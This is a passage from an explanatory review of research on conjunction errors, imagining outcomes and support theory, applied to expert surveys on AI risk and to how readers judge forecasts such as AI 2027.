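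The violinist experiment does not rule out a misunderstanding, though. Someone who takes "most probable" to mean "best supported by what I have just read" would also choose the music lessons. Other evidence suggests that people are better at judging support than probability. In one study covered by the review, experimenters asked 200 students at University College London questions such as whether they could ski or liked cigars. Other students there then judged how probable each fact was for a male or a female student and how strongly the student's sex supported it, and they repeated these judgments 7–10 days later. Their judgments of support were more accurate and more stable than their judgments of probability, and predicted the direction of their errors about probability.

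This account is close to Tversky and Kahneman's, because the formula for support is also one way to define how representative the evidence is of a claim. It therefore has trouble explaining some of the same results. In the problem about two unrelated men, some people made the error even though one man's heart attack was no evidence of the other's age. The problem about aliens raises the same difficulty, because participants had no evidence about them.

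### Quantum models

Some researchers model judgments with the mathematics of quantum theory, without assuming that the brain relies on quantum physics. In this mathematics, answering one question can change the answer to the next, as often happens in opinion polls. In a standard example from 1997, Gallup asked half of a poll's respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and then whether Al Gore was, and asked the other half in the reverse order.

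In a simple quantum model, an arrow represents a person's state of mind, and each possible answer has its own direction. The probability of an answer is the square of the cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction. Giving an answer turns the arrow to that answer's direction. Suppose Linda's description puts the arrow at 0°, "feminist" is at 30° and "bank teller" is at 80°. The probability of "bank teller" is about 3%. But someone who first thinks of Linda as a feminist (75%) and then as a bank teller (41% from the new position) gets about 31% for the combination. On this account, people find it easier to picture Linda as a bank teller once they think of her as a feminist.

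Tentori and Crupi (2013), in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, argue that existing findings either contradict the quantum approach or give it only limited support. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, proved that ordinary probability theory can model essentially any set of answers to a sequence of questions, as long as answering a question is allowed to change a person's state of mind. A good fit to one set of conjunction data is therefore weak evidence for a quantum model. To rule out ordinary models, researchers would need data on judgments made jointly that violate a Bell inequality, which limits how strongly the answers can be correlated in any ordinary model.

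### What readers of scenarios might be getting wrong

If wording explains the conjunction error, a reader who calls *AI 2027* "likely" may only mean that it is believable. She would then have made no mistake about probability, but anyone who treated her answer as a forecast would be misreading it. Asking her to bet on a clearly defined event would help show how probable she thinks that event is.

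If readers average the probabilities of a story's steps, a chain of steps that are each 80% likely would seem 80% likely whatever its length, and adding a nearly certain step would raise the estimate. But most of the experiments used only two events, so it is uncertain how far people average over a long plot.

Noise would matter most for very improbable stories. With d = 0.05, readers would on average give a scenario with a true probability of one in a thousand a probability of about 5%. Asking more readers would not remove this bias, because their errors would tend to be in the same direction. The same noise would hardly change the average estimate for the core claim if its probability were near 50%.

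Under quantum models, and under the ordinary models that Tull and Ozawa describe, the order in which people read about events could affect how likely those events seem. A reader who has just imagined the theft of an AI company's software may judge a government takeover differently from someone who considers the takeover first.

Readers are especially likely to confuse support with probability in scenarios, because scenario writers choose details that fit current events. Suppose that growing rivalry between two countries raises the chance of a major software theft in a given year from 2% to 10%. The rivalry is then strong evidence for the theft, and a reader may find the story more convincing once it includes the theft. But there is still a 90% chance that no such theft will happen that year. The violinist experiment suggests that readers would find the theft more persuasive than a much more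 likely prediction unrelated to the rivalry.

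## Conjunction errors in experts' forecasts of politics and technology

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

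Relations are suspended whenever both events happen, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first, but it was more than three times as high.

Tversky and Kahneman gave the same forecasters another problem, and had given similar ones to 245 students in Vancouver that April. The detailed version always added a possible cause, and each person saw only one version of each problem.

| Who judged | Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Both together |
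|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

Everyone answered on a nine-point scale: less than 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, and 50% or more. The table shows geometric means, a kind of average that a few high answers affect less. More than half of the options were 2% or lower, which may have pulled the answers down, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. But the scale can't easily explain the differences between the groups, because they all used the same one.

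The effect was smaller for the oil forecast than for the Poland forecast. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a large fall in oil consumption already makes people think of a price rise, so mentioning one adds little. A suspension of diplomatic relations is less likely to make people think of an invasion of Poland.

### What a forecaster can learn from the question

The best objection to these experiments is that the two groups had different information. Reading about an invasion of Poland may show a forecaster a way for relations to break down that she hadn't considered. If so, she has good reason to give a higher probability than someone who reads only about the suspension.

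Suppose she would have given the suspension a probability of 0.1%, because she could think of no likely reason for it. The question then makes her consider an invasion of Poland. She gives an invasion a probability of 1% and thinks it would lead to a suspension 40% of the time, so her estimate for both events is 0.4%. She should now give the suspension alone at least 0.4%, and if she does, her estimates break no rule of probability.

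This defends the individual forecasters, and we can't tell from the experiment how many of them would have broken the rule if they had seen both statements. We also can't tell which estimate was worse. The mention of an invasion may have made the second group too confident, or the first group may have overlooked a real danger. Neither event happened in 1983, but both groups had given very low estimates, so the outcome doesn't show which estimate was better.

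Despite this objection, similar groups of professionals gave average estimates that can't both be right. Anyone who commissioned a forecast would have received a very different number depending on the wording. If the second group's estimate was reasonable, the first group's was at least three times too low.

The added causes were also probably not new to the people making the estimates. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, and professional forecasters would have known that a Soviet invasion was possible. Tversky and Kahneman describe the California earthquake as anticipated and the mention of it as a reminder. But people can know about a danger and still leave it out of an estimate, so a reminder could change their answers for good reasons.

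Mentioning a detail probably accounts for only part of the effect. In the Linda problem, the words "whether or not" she was a feminist raised the average rating only about half as much as saying that she was one. To test this in forecasts, a third group could estimate the chance of a suspension "whether or not Russia invades Poland". If the forecasters in Istanbul had only needed a reminder, this group's average should be at least as high as the average for the invasion and suspension together.

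The strongest evidence that experts make real conjunction errors comes from medicine. The internists saw the combination of symptoms and the single symptom in the same list, so they had the same information about both, and most still made the error. But we can't infer from their answers how often political forecasters make it.

A reader of *AI 2027* could learn something in the same way. She may never have considered that the theft of an AI company's software could lead a government to take control of the company. Reading about it could justify a higher estimate of the probability of a government takeover. But her estimate for a theft followed by a takeover should still be no higher than her new estimate for a takeover from any cause, and she needs to make both estimates to check this.

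### AI researchers on human extinction

In October 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. To find out how much wording mattered, they asked each researcher one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

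| Cause in the question | Researchers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. People could also use an AI under their control to make a deadly virus, for example. The outcome in the second question therefore can't be more likely than the outcome in the first, but the median answer to the second question was twice as high.

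This is much weaker evidence of a conjunction error than the similar-looking result from Istanbul. The difference between the medians is misleading because people tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%. If hardly anyone answers in between, the median is 5% when 47% of a group answer 10% or more, but 10% when 51% do. The share answering 10% or more differed by four percentage points between the two groups, and with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

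Some researchers may also have read the second question as taking the loss of control as given, and estimated only how likely it was to end in extinction. That probability could well be higher than the answer to the first question. Others may have given a higher number because the second question reminded them of a specific danger, so the objection about information applies here too.

The third question also narrows the first, by adding a deadline, but the share of researchers who gave 10% or more was lower, as it should be. A loss of control helps explain how extinction would come about, while a deadline only excludes some futures. Tversky and Kahneman's account would predict this pattern, but the difference between the first two questions is too small to confirm that account.

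Grace and colleagues asked all participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On average, participants gave the extremely bad outcome 9%, and 38% of them gave it 10% or more.

For the first extinction question, the average was 16.2% and the share was 47%. Extinction is only one kind of extremely bad outcome, and assuming that such powerful machines will exist should, if anything, make such an outcome more likely. So the 9% should have been the higher figure. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because the samples were large and everyone who answered the extinction question had also received the one about outcomes. A more likely reason is that the outcomes question made people divide 100%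 among five outcomes, so they could raise one only by lowering another, while the extinction question had no such constraint. Grace and colleagues put more weight on the medians, which were 5% for both questions, and considered the answers mostly consistent.

Some researchers objected to the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, complained that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Specifying a mechanism would have made the questions clearer, but it might have raised the estimates, even though extinction by any one mechanism is less likely than extinction from all causes combined. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully.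 Katja Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers were concerned about such risks.

Dietterich's doubt seems reasonable, since the whole survey took a median of about 16 minutes. But thinking longer might not have lowered the estimates. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median estimate of 9% for extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. As Grace and colleagues note about a similar result, people may think more about a danger because they are already worried about it.

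### All tasks and all occupations

The largest inconsistency in the survey concerned the automation of work. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Grace and colleagues combined the answers to each question into one forecast. The forecast probability reached 50% by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

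An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should also be able to do every occupation. Yet researchers expected the second milestone 69 years after the first, and the gap had also been more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap. If both questions describe the same event, the difference must come from the wording. But participants may have seen tasks and occupations as less closely connected than that. The questions also differed in other ways. For example, only the one about tasks asked participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption would lead to earlier dates, but it could explain a 69-year gap only if participants thought a very serious disruption was quite likely.

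The questions that came first are a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, participants gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and predicted when this would happen. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics. Participants therefore had a very difficult case in mind when they considered all occupations, whereas those who judged "every task" may not have had anything so specific in mind.

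If this is right, the details made the outcome seem less likely because they were obstacles to it, and thinking of the hardest job to automate gave researchers a reason to expect a long wait. The invasion of Poland, by contrast, gave forecasters a reason to expect a suspension of relations, so concrete details can push estimates in either direction. In both cases, people seem to have judged an event by the examples they had in mind, without considering everything the description covered.

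Researchers' answers also changed when a question was reworded without adding any details. When some were asked how likely machines were to be able to do all tasks by certain years, their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. When others were asked how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities, their forecast reached 50% after 17 years. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from a 2023 study led by the economist Ezra Karger. College graduates who saw examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates of the existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who didn't. So when differently worded questions receive incompatible answers, the cause isn't necessarily a conjunction error.

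All these figures are AI researchers' estimates from October 2023, and newer surveys can't show whether the same inconsistencies remain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly changed version of the first extinction question before the event. But these people had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and they picked from ranges of probabilities, whereas the researchers had entered a number. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters every month, but these are different experts and they answered different questions. The surveys covered timelines in April and May 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and dangers in May and June, in *Forecasting Major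 Risks from AI* (2026).

### Checking each expert's answers against one another

Researchers can avoid the problem of comparing separate groups by checking whether each person's answers are consistent. The AI Impacts survey allowed this because many participants estimated how likely AI was to reach a milestone within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. Anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20, so the probability can't fall as the period gets longer.

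About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered such questions (7%) gave a longer period a lower probability at least once. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 of nearly 18,000 answers for this reason. Some of these people had probably misread the question, since a number of them gave probabilities that added up to 100% on other questions, as if the three periods were separate alternatives. AI researchers can break a basic rule of probability even when the relevant statements are side by side, but few did so here. The three periods differ only in length, and nothing makes a shorter one seem a better fit.

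Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) made more demanding checks in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour. Participants forecast economic growth and other outcomes overall, and again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress.

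The three kinds of progress were meant to cover every possibility, so a person's overall forecast should lie between her lowest and highest forecasts for the three. Someone who expects growth of 2% with slow progress, 2.5% with moderate progress and 4% with rapid progress contradicts herself if she expects 5% overall. Karger and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities of the three kinds of progress added up to 100%, and whether unemployment and the shares of different kinds of jobs added up to more than 100%. They also looked for answers that were unusual but not illogical, such as very high growth or an effect of AI opposite to the one most people forecast.

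Karger and colleagues invited the experts whose answers failed a check to correct them. They then removed a person's forecasts for any outcome where the overall figure still lay outside the range of the other three. The table shows how many people remained in the main results for economic growth and for labour-force participation, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

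| Group | Surveyed | Remained for growth | Remained for participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 60 |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 47 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 34 |
| General public | 401 | 261 | 226 |

Karger and colleagues excluded 13 (8%) of the 159 economists, AI experts and superforecasters from the results for growth and 18 (11%) from those for participation, because they had kept inconsistent answers after a chance to correct them. The number who gave inconsistent answers at first may have been considerably higher. Among the public, 35% were excluded for growth and 44% for participation. The public wasn't invited to make corrections, so the roughly fourfold difference in exclusions isn't a fair measure of how much more consistent the experts were.

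The inconsistent answers had little effect on the overall results. For example, the economists' median forecast for growth by 2030 with rapid AI progress was 3.5% before the corrections and removals, and 3.3% afterwards. But an inconsistent forecast can be a serious problem for someone who relies on a single expert.

None of these checks directly tests for conjunction errors. For example, Karger and colleagues could have asked experts for the probability of growth above 4% and for the probability of both rapid AI progress and growth above 4%. An expert could pass every check and still give the second a higher probability than the first.

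The checks also let through many other inconsistent answers. Suppose an economist gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%, and expects growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4% respectively. Her overall forecast should be close to the weighted average:

0.40 × 2% + 0.45 × 2.5% + 0.15 × 4% ≈ 2.5%.

If she gave 3.8% instead, her answer would still lie between 2% and 4%, but it would make sense only if rapid progress were very likely, and she had given that a probability of 15%. Karger and colleagues compared overall forecasts with this average, but flagged only differences of more than five times the overall forecast. For a forecast of 3.8%, that means a difference of more than 19 percentage points, so hers would have passed.

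## How imagining or explaining an outcome raises its judged likelihood

A forecaster's estimates can pass every consistency check and still all be too high, possibly because she has imagined the outcome. Imagining an outcome can make even the core claim seem more likely, and comparing that claim with a more detailed version won't reveal this.

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning, even though both groups had lived through the same campaign.

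In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match. But the two groups didn't differ in their predictions of the team's season record, so the effect doesn't extend to every related judgment.

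### Building a path to the outcome

In their 1973 paper on availability, Tversky and Kahneman described two ways of judging whether a couple will divorce. One is to recall similar couples and see how many have divorced. The other is to make up stories that end in this couple's divorce, and judge by how plausible the stories are or how easily they come to mind. People tend to use stories when an event seems so unique that past cases don't help. The event then seems probable if they can think of many reasonable stories or one especially compelling one, and impossible or very unlikely if they can't think of any.

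Kahneman and Tversky (1981) later called this way of judging *the simulation heuristic*, because it resembles running a computer model. A person can imagine starting conditions and see what follows, or imagine an ending and look for a path to it. The easier it is to imagine a way to reach an outcome, the more probable it seems.

When people are told to imagine an outcome, they think of ways it could happen. One of Carroll's students might have pictured Carter winning the election by taking several large states, and perhaps never pictured a way for Ford to win. When she then estimated Carter's chances, she could easily recall how he might win, but she would have had to work out from scratch how Ford might. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a compelling scenario also makes it harder to think of others, especially ones that end differently.

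They also suggested that the stories people make up are too simple, because only the most obvious things change in them and the changes rarely affect one another. In a conflict, people find it easier to think of their own plans than their opponent's. A chess player may therefore imagine a winning attack against an opponent who hardly responds to it, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman called the "fallacy of initiative".

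### Arrests, prizes and cable television

In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter tested the effect with events in people's own lives. Participants asked to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Participants might have been trying to give the answers the experimenters wanted, so the researchers telephoned people later the same day with what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Those who had imagined an arrest still gave higher estimates of their chance of being arrested, and nobody reported noticing a connection.

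The researchers then tested whether imagining something could change behaviour. They told some homeowners about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. When the homeowners later had the chance to subscribe, about 47% of those who had imagined having the service did so, compared with about 20% of those who had only received the information. This is a large effect for a brief exercise, but it is weaker evidence about judged probability, because imagining the service may simply have made people want it more.

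In 1983, Anderson found that the more often people imagined doing something, such as donating blood, the more likely they thought they were to do it. He had told them not to imagine exactly the same event twice, so each time they pictured a different way of doing it. We can't tell whether their estimates rose because they had pictured more ways or because they had practiced imagining the outcome.

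A higher estimate may be partly justified for actions like these, because someone who imagines donating blood may also be planning to do it. *Imagining and explaining hypothetical scenarios* (Sparks, Harris and Raats, 2003) reports two postal experiments, with 334 and 328 people, in which imagining and explaining the outcome changed people's expectations of eating less fat more than their expectations of developing heart disease. People can act on a plan to change their diet, but they have much less control over an illness and even less over a national election.

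### When the outcome is hard to picture

If the effect depends on how easily people can imagine an outcome, trying to imagine one that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985) by telling students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read that it caused familiar symptoms, such as muscle aches and severe headaches. Others read that it caused symptoms that are hard to picture, such as a vague sense of disorientation and an inflamed liver.

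Imagining the disease with familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it. Students who tried to imagine the disease with obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description.

Those who struggled to imagine the disease had probably thought about it more than those who only read about it. If extra attention alone raised estimates, theirs should have gone up. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the disease was unlikely. In the same way, a man who has to list eight habits that endanger his heart has more reasons to worry than one who lists three, but he may find the last few hard to think of and conclude that his risk can't be very high.

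Difficulty imagining an outcome can be evidence that it is unlikely. If an engineer looks for a way a bridge could fail and finds none, she has some reason to think it safe. But an outcome can also be hard to imagine just because it is unfamiliar. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study by Kates of people who managed land on flood plains. The managers seemed to treat the largest recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about, and Kates blamed slow progress in flood control partly on people's inability to imagine floods unlike any that had occurred.

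The reversal therefore suggests that people will underestimate unprecedented events when they have to imagine them unaided. A detailed scenario removes this difficulty because the writer has already worked out how the outcome could happen. A reader's estimate may then rise a lot and, as with the forecasters in Istanbul, the rise may or may not be justified.

### Treating the outcome as true

The ease of imagining an outcome may not fully explain the effect. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people imagined or explained a possibility and became more confident in it. He argued that to do either task, people temporarily assume that the possibility is true and then ask how well it would account for what they know. On this view, any task that makes people treat a claim as true raises their confidence in it.

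Koehler thought that assuming an outcome will happen affects how people understand the problem, how they judge the evidence and what they look for next. A student in 1976 who assumed that Carter would win might have seen the election as a question of whether voters wanted change, taken Carter's lack of experience in Washington as an advantage, and looked for more signs that voters were tired of Ford. Another student, who assumed that Ford would win, could have seen the same inexperience as a weakness. Both would have found real evidence, but they would have looked less hard for evidence against their assumptions.

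The two accounts are hard to tell apart. Carroll's students who both imagined and explained the outcome gave much the same estimates as those who only imagined it. Carroll took this as support for availability, since finding causes as well made no difference. But Koehler's account also fits, because both groups had already assumed the outcome was true. It can also explain the disease experiment if students who couldn't form a convincing picture concluded that the assumption fitted badly with what they knew.

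The accounts differ more clearly when a person doesn't try to picture anything. In Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork's *Inflation of Conditional Predictions* (2006), 30 students in Israel saw 45 pairs of Hebrew words. For each pair, they estimated what percentage of people would say the second word if asked to respond to the first with whatever came to mind. The researchers knew the true percentages from an earlier survey.

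| Word pairs | People who gave the second word | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No association | 0% | 8% |
| Weak association | 4% | 62% |
| Strong association | 24% | 79% |

The students' estimates averaged 49.6%, more than five times the true figure of 9.4%. Every student overestimated on average, and the group overestimated on all 45 pairs. Koriat and colleagues suggest that seeing the second word makes people notice the features of the first that fit it. Someone who sees "garden" and "spade" together thinks of digging, but someone who sees only "garden" might think of flowers, grass or a fence. If the second word had been "fence", that pair might have seemed just as natural. Several answers can therefore each seem likely, even when their estimated probabilities add up to more than 100%.

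This supports Koehler's idea that considering an outcome changes how people see the evidence. It also shows that the resulting estimates can be far too high, whereas the Carter and Ford experiment showed only that two groups differed. Still, some of the students may have rated how closely the words were related instead of estimating a percentage, and guessing other people's associations is quite different from predicting an election.

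Koriat and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which Hoch asked people for reasons why a future event might happen and reasons why it might not. The side people considered first had more influence on their estimates. If they had weighed all their reasons together, the order should have made no difference. Hirt and Markman (1995) call the effect of explaining an outcome the "explanation bias", and they studied whether explaining an alternative could reduce it.

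Imagining consequences can also make people's beliefs more accurate when they have good information. In a set of experiments, Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues found that pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of risk during the COVID-19 pandemic. The MCAB Lab, a psychology laboratory, describes the experiments in *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*.

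### Imagining the same event again

Anderson's participants imagined a new version of the event each time. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, tested what happens when people imagine exactly the same event repeatedly. They asked 30 students at Boston University to list people, places and objects from their own lives, then randomly combined a person, a place and an object. For each of 90 combinations, a student had 12.5 seconds to imagine an event involving all three that could happen within five years. A third of the events had to be pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral.

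The next day, students imagined half of the events four times and the others once, without adding details. They then rated each event from 1 to 5 for plausibility and for how easy it was to imagine. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility rather than likelihood because the events were so specific that students might have rated nearly all of them very unlikely.

*Coming to Grips With the Past* (De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) used almost the same method to study imagined alternatives to past events. Students recalled events from their lives and imagined a better, worse or neutral alternative. For example, a student who had missed a film because a friend's credit card failed might imagine that the card had worked. The researchers analysed 30 students' ratings of only those alternatives they had not thought of before. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

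| Imagined event | Plausibility: once | Plausibility: four times | Ease: once | Ease: four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant future event | 2.47 | 2.81 | 3.04 | 4.02 |
| Unpleasant future event | 2.27 | 2.77 | 3.04 | 3.98 |
| Neutral future event | 2.66 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 3.77 |
| Better past | 2.89 | 2.59 | 3.52 | 3.96 |
| Worse past | 3.02 | 2.86 | 3.68 | 4.08 |
| Neutral change to the past | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.85 |

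Repeatedly imagining pleasant and unpleasant future events made them seem more plausible, but the small rise for neutral events could easily have been chance. Unpleasant events changed the most. After imagining events once, students found the unpleasant ones least plausible, which matched their expectations of daily life. When Szpunar and Schacter asked 15 of the students what share of their experiences over the next five years would be negative, the average answer was 18%. After four imaginings, the difference in plausibility between the three kinds of event had disappeared.

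Students whose plausibility ratings rose more also tended to report larger increases in ease (a correlation of 0.42), detail (0.38) and emotional arousal (0.59). These correlations come from only 30 people and can't show which change caused which. Detail increased even though the students had tried not to add any, perhaps because they saw the original details more clearly. A later brain-imaging study, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, also found that participants rated events they had imagined more often as more detailed and plausible.

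Repeatedly imagining alternatives to past events had the opposite effect. The alternatives seemed less plausible, even though they became more detailed and easier to imagine. This is a problem for any account that explains judged likelihood by ease of imagining alone.

De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people compare an imagined alternative to the past with what happened, and that each time they imagine it again, they notice more that would have had to be different. A future event hasn't happened yet, so people have nothing to compare it with, and extra detail doesn't expose any conflict. If this is right, rereading a forecast with specific dates, such as *AI 2027*, should persuade readers less as those dates pass and they can check it against events, though nobody in these experiments read a forecast.

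### Writing a personal story with AI

AI can now help people imagine how a large event would affect their own lives. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that asks a person about her circumstances, plans how the event would affect her and writes the opening of a story about her. She then continues the story, and whenever she pauses, the system suggests a few words that she can accept or ignore.

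They tested it in two experiments, with 1,007 and 894 participants. In the first, people spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, caused by cuts to science funding. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group read a short story by an expert on the same broad topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

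Afterwards, participants rated how close the issue felt, such as how clearly they could imagine funding cuts affecting them personally. They also answered policy questions, such as how much the government should spend. The table shows how much higher the average was among people who had used the system to write about the issue. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary.

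| Experiment and comparison group | Closeness | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, expert vignette | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, unrelated story | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Satellites, expert vignette | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellites, unrelated story | 0.90 | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.36 means that the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the vignette. The effect on closeness was nearly the same in both experiments, but support for satellite security rose much more than support for science funding. Support for science funding rose only a little, and the difference from the group who wrote an unrelated story could have been chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years.

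The comparison with the vignettes doesn't isolate the effect of a personal story. In the science experiment, the vignette described a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, while the personal stories were about delayed care. The groups therefore read or wrote about different consequences of science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured every outcome straight after the task, so we don't know how long the effects lasted.

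A specific detail can make an event easier to picture, but it also gives readers something definite to reject. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in comments about what had worked and in comments about what hadn't. One participant thought such a wait was unrealistic in "life or death situations like cancer". In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive criticisms were that the story was implausible, including one that it was "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

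Ashkinaze and colleagues measured closeness but did not ask how likely a satellite attack or a 14-month wait was. Many participants said they had discovered how much they relied on satellites, for example to pay by card. Someone who learns this has good reason to feel that an attack would affect her, and perhaps to support spending to prevent one, even if she thinks an attack is no more likely than before.

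## How listing the ways something could happen raises its estimate

Listing the ways an event could happen can change people's estimates of its probability, even though the event is the same. In a 1997 experiment, the psychologists Rottenstreich and Tversky asked about death from homicide and about death from homicide "by an acquaintance or by a stranger". People gave the longer description a higher probability, although both cover the same deaths.

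Unpacking means replacing a general event with a list of the specific ways it could happen. Unlike adding a detail to a scenario, unpacking leaves out no cases, so the probability should stay the same.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for A seems to the person judging it. As Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) explain in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, support can come from data, such as the homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how well a student fits the stereotype of an engineer. If exactly one of A and B is true, then

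judged P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Now suppose that A can happen in two ways, A1 and A2, which can't both occur. The theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

*Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) gives the example of Joe, who may fly to Miami this year. People tend to give more support to "Joe will fly to Miami for business or for pleasure" than to "Joe will fly to Miami", because the list may remind them of a kind of trip they had overlooked or make them take it more seriously. If they judge the business trip and the pleasure trip separately, their support for the two adds up to even more.

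Suppose a detective knows that exactly one of four people stole a painting. The evidence against each is equally strong, so each has a support of 10 and should get a probability of 25%. But when the detective thinks about Ann, she compares Ann with "someone else" and gives that vague alternative less than the 30 that the other three suspects should get in total.

| Alternative to Ann | Support for the alternative | Judged probability that Ann did it |
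|---|---|---|
| "Someone else" | 15 | 40% |
| "Ben, Carla or Dev" | 20 | 33% |
| Ben, Carla and Dev, judged separately and added up | 30 | 25% |

If she compares each of the four suspects in turn with "someone else", she gives each of them 40%, a total of 160%. She may never notice, because each judgment adds up to 100% by itself, with 40% for Ann, for example, and 60% for someone else.

Totals from people's actual judgments follow much the same pattern. Koehler and colleagues told 115 students and staff at Stanford that various students were majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course each had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major for each course, but the names changed between questions so that nobody felt obliged to make the answers add up to 100%. Only 7 of the 115 participants had totals across the four majors of 100% or less.

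The totals were higher for statistics and Western civilization, which are typical courses for social scientists, than for French literature and modern physics. Taking statistics fits all four majors, but it can't make all four more probable when the student has exactly one of them. Koehler and colleagues suggest that when the evidence for one possibility is strong, people look less carefully at the others. In their formula, the alternatives to A keep only a fraction w of their full support:

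w = 1 − b × s(A),

where b is a positive number. Suppose b is 0.05 and the detective starts with weak evidence, so that each suspect has a support of 4. Then w is 0.8, each suspect gets about 29%, and the total is about 118%. If new evidence raises each suspect's support to 10, w falls to 0.5 and the total rises to 160%. Brenner and Koehler report that people's totals did rise in this way for a murder story with five suspects, once they had read more incriminating information about all of them. News that makes several incompatible futures easier to believe could likewise raise a reader's estimate of every one of them.

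### Causes missing from a list

Engineers use fault trees, which sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches, to estimate how often it will fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012) studied what happens when a tree is incomplete, using one for a car that won't start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and, last, "all other problems".

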